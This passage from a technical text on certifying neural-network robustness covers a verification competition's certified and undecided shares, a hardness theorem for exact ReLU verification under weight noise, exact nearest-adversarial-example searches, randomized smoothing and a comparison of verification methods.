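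These errors are harder to catch than errors in the semidefinite algorithm for quadratics, whose dual certificate anyone can check with one matrix factorization. To provide a checkable proof, a branch-and-bound run would have to record a valid bound for every branch it discards. Researchers have begun to produce such proofs for networks, and the competition's organizers name them as a long-term goal.

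### How much remains undecided

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with methods that make certificates easier to obtain, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Every image on which the verifier finished is settled, so the robust accuracy lies between the certified share and the certified share plus the timeouts:

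| Images and budget per pixel | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified | Timeouts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| 10 classes, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
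| 200 classes, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
| 200 classes, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

In the first pair, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could still be more robust. The 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time.

These undecided shares are much smaller than the nearly one third that Dathathri and colleagues reported in 2020 for a network on similar photographs, partly because the training favours networks that are easy to verify.

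### Random noise on the weights

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not guarantee fast exact verification, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with a small probability of error. Noise could have helped if hard networks depended on exact coincidences between weights that would never occur in practice.

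In the model, an adversary chooses a network, and independent Gaussian noise then changes every weight and bias. The resulting values are clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded. The theorem is that no always-correct verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network. This holds even for noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and for networks with one hidden layer whose hidden units each have at most three inputs.

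The proof turns a 3SAT formula with m clauses into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Four hidden units per clause make the highest output in this box equal to one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60 from each.

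Noise on all the weights also shifts the output by an amount proportional to m. At this noise level, the shift is less than m/60 except with probability at most e^(−m/8), so the noise almost never changes the correct answer. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula.

Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. The theorem also concerns only the exact question, and these particular networks become easy once the budget is relaxed. The following argument is derived from the construction. Take the centre of the box as the input and δ = ½, so that the budget covers the whole box. The output at the centre is −m/6, well below the threshold of 19m/60. Fixing the variables one at a time always leads to an assignment that makes at least 7/8 of the clauses true. Moving from the centre towards the corner for this assignment,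 but going t ≥ 1 times as far, gives an output of at least

(7/8)·m·t/3.

This exceeds the threshold once t is above 1.086. Setting γ = 1.2 also leaves enough margin to cover the noise, so a fast algorithm can return an attack except with a tiny probability.

For the networks in an earlier section that admit no finite factor, the scores in the two cases differ by only a constant. Noise on thousands of weights can outweigh that constant, so Soltanalian's argument doesn't apply directly to these networks. The theorem leaves open whether noise makes the relaxed problem tractable for all networks.

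### A measured ratio for one input

For the trained networks in an earlier section, the ratio of attack distance to certified distance replaced γ. Any attack and any valid certificate give such a ratio for a single input, and the ratio bounds how far either distance can be from r₀.

For the quadratic classifier with three features, the SDP certifies the origin up to 0.894, and one rounded attack shrinks to a distance of about 1.10. The measured ratio is 1.23, much better than the factor of about 3 that the general rounding argument guarantees here. In the two-unit network, Fast-Lin certifies 0.91, and the change (5.1, −5.1) flips the label, which gives a ratio of 5.6. No theorem bounds this ratio, and it grows without limit as κ shrinks.

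A proved factor is also useful because it holds for every classifier in the class and is known before the algorithm runs, whereas a measured ratio is known only afterwards. The training method of the previous section depends on this guarantee because it attacks thousands of candidate classifiers that nobody has seen in advance.

When a measured ratio is large, an exact verifier can show whether the attack or the certificate was weak. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) starts its search for the nearest adversarial example from one found by the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack. It then uses bisection with Reluplex until the range that contains r₀ is at most 0.001 wide.

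They applied this to ten handwritten digits, with each of the nine other digits as a target. One network had ordinary training and the other had been trained on PGD attacks. Both had fewer than 100 hidden units, because Reluplex could not handle much more. The distances are averages over the searches that finished:

| Training | Norm | Searches finished | Gradient-based attack | Nearest adversarial example |
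|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| With PGD attacks | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| With PGD attacks | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

Under ℓ∞, the attack came within about 12% of the smallest possible distance on average, but in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and restarting it after random steps helped little. It found the nearest adversarial example when it was first moved a small step towards it.

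On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, training with PGD attacks raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, the increase can't be explained by the attack becoming less effective. The result covers only ten images and two very small networks, so it doesn't prove that the defence works as well on larger networks.

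An unfinished search still gives a measured ratio, though it may be large.

### Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomized smoothing provides certificates for networks of any size, but these certificates don't apply to the original network. The method builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input and outputs the label that the original network gives most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if this label has probability p > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, the new classifier keeps it for every change of ℓ2 norm below

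σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.64.

For a linear classifier, smoothing changes no labels, and the formula gives exactly the ℓ2 radius r₀. In general, the original and smoothed classifiers can differ greatly. Suppose a network with 784 inputs gives the wrong label only in a tiny ball whose edge is 0.01 away from the input, so its exact radius there is 0.01. Noisy copies of the input almost never land in the ball, so the smoothed classifier can have a large certificate at the same input. If the original network is deployed instead, that certificate does not protect it against the attack at 0.01.

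Smoothing also slows the classifier, because each prediction needs many runs of the network. The method works best for ℓ2 budgets. A change of up to ε in each of 784 pixels can have an ℓ2 norm of 28ε, so the certified ℓ2 distance of 0.64 covers all per-pixel changes only up to about 0.023.

### Which method suits which classifier

The table compares the three families that examine the classifier as it is:

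| | Relaxed-budget algorithms | Exact verifiers | Fast one-sided bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers covered | Linear and quadratic, with a proved factor | ReLU networks and many other architectures | Almost any architecture whose units have linear bounds |
| Answer | Attack within γδ or certificate at δ | Attack within δ, certificate at δ or timeout | Certificate or no answer |
| Worst-case time | Polynomial | Exponential in the number of units that can switch | Polynomial |
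| Guarantee on tightness | γ, for example 4.6 for quadratics with 784 features | Exact if the run finishes | None |
| Scale reached | Hundreds of features, at minutes per SDP in 2019 | Millions of parameters, with many timeouts | Over 10,000 units in tens of seconds in 2018, and far more on graphics processors |
| Numerical soundness | Dual certificate that is easy to check | Depends on the code and on rounding; false certificates occur | Valid in exact arithmetic; rounding needs separate care |

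For a quadratic classifier under an ℓ∞ budget, the semidefinite algorithm is the natural first choice. If it finds only an attack that exceeds the original budget but stays within the relaxed one, an exact method can then determine whether any attack exists within the original budget.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor for ReLU networks in general, so the choice between a fast bound and an exact verifier depends on size and on how much an undecided input matters. A fast bound is enough for screening thousands of inputs or computing a certificate at every training step. An exact verifier is worth the extra computation when a few inputs matter a great deal, or when a measured ratio is too large to be useful. It is best to run a fast attack and a fast bound first, as most exact verifiers do, and to split cases only for the inputs that remain undecided.

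Randomized smoothing is the better choice if the network is too large for any of these methods, the budget is in the ℓ2 norm and the owner can deploy the smoothed classifier. Smoothing provides no certificate for a deployed network that can't be replaced.
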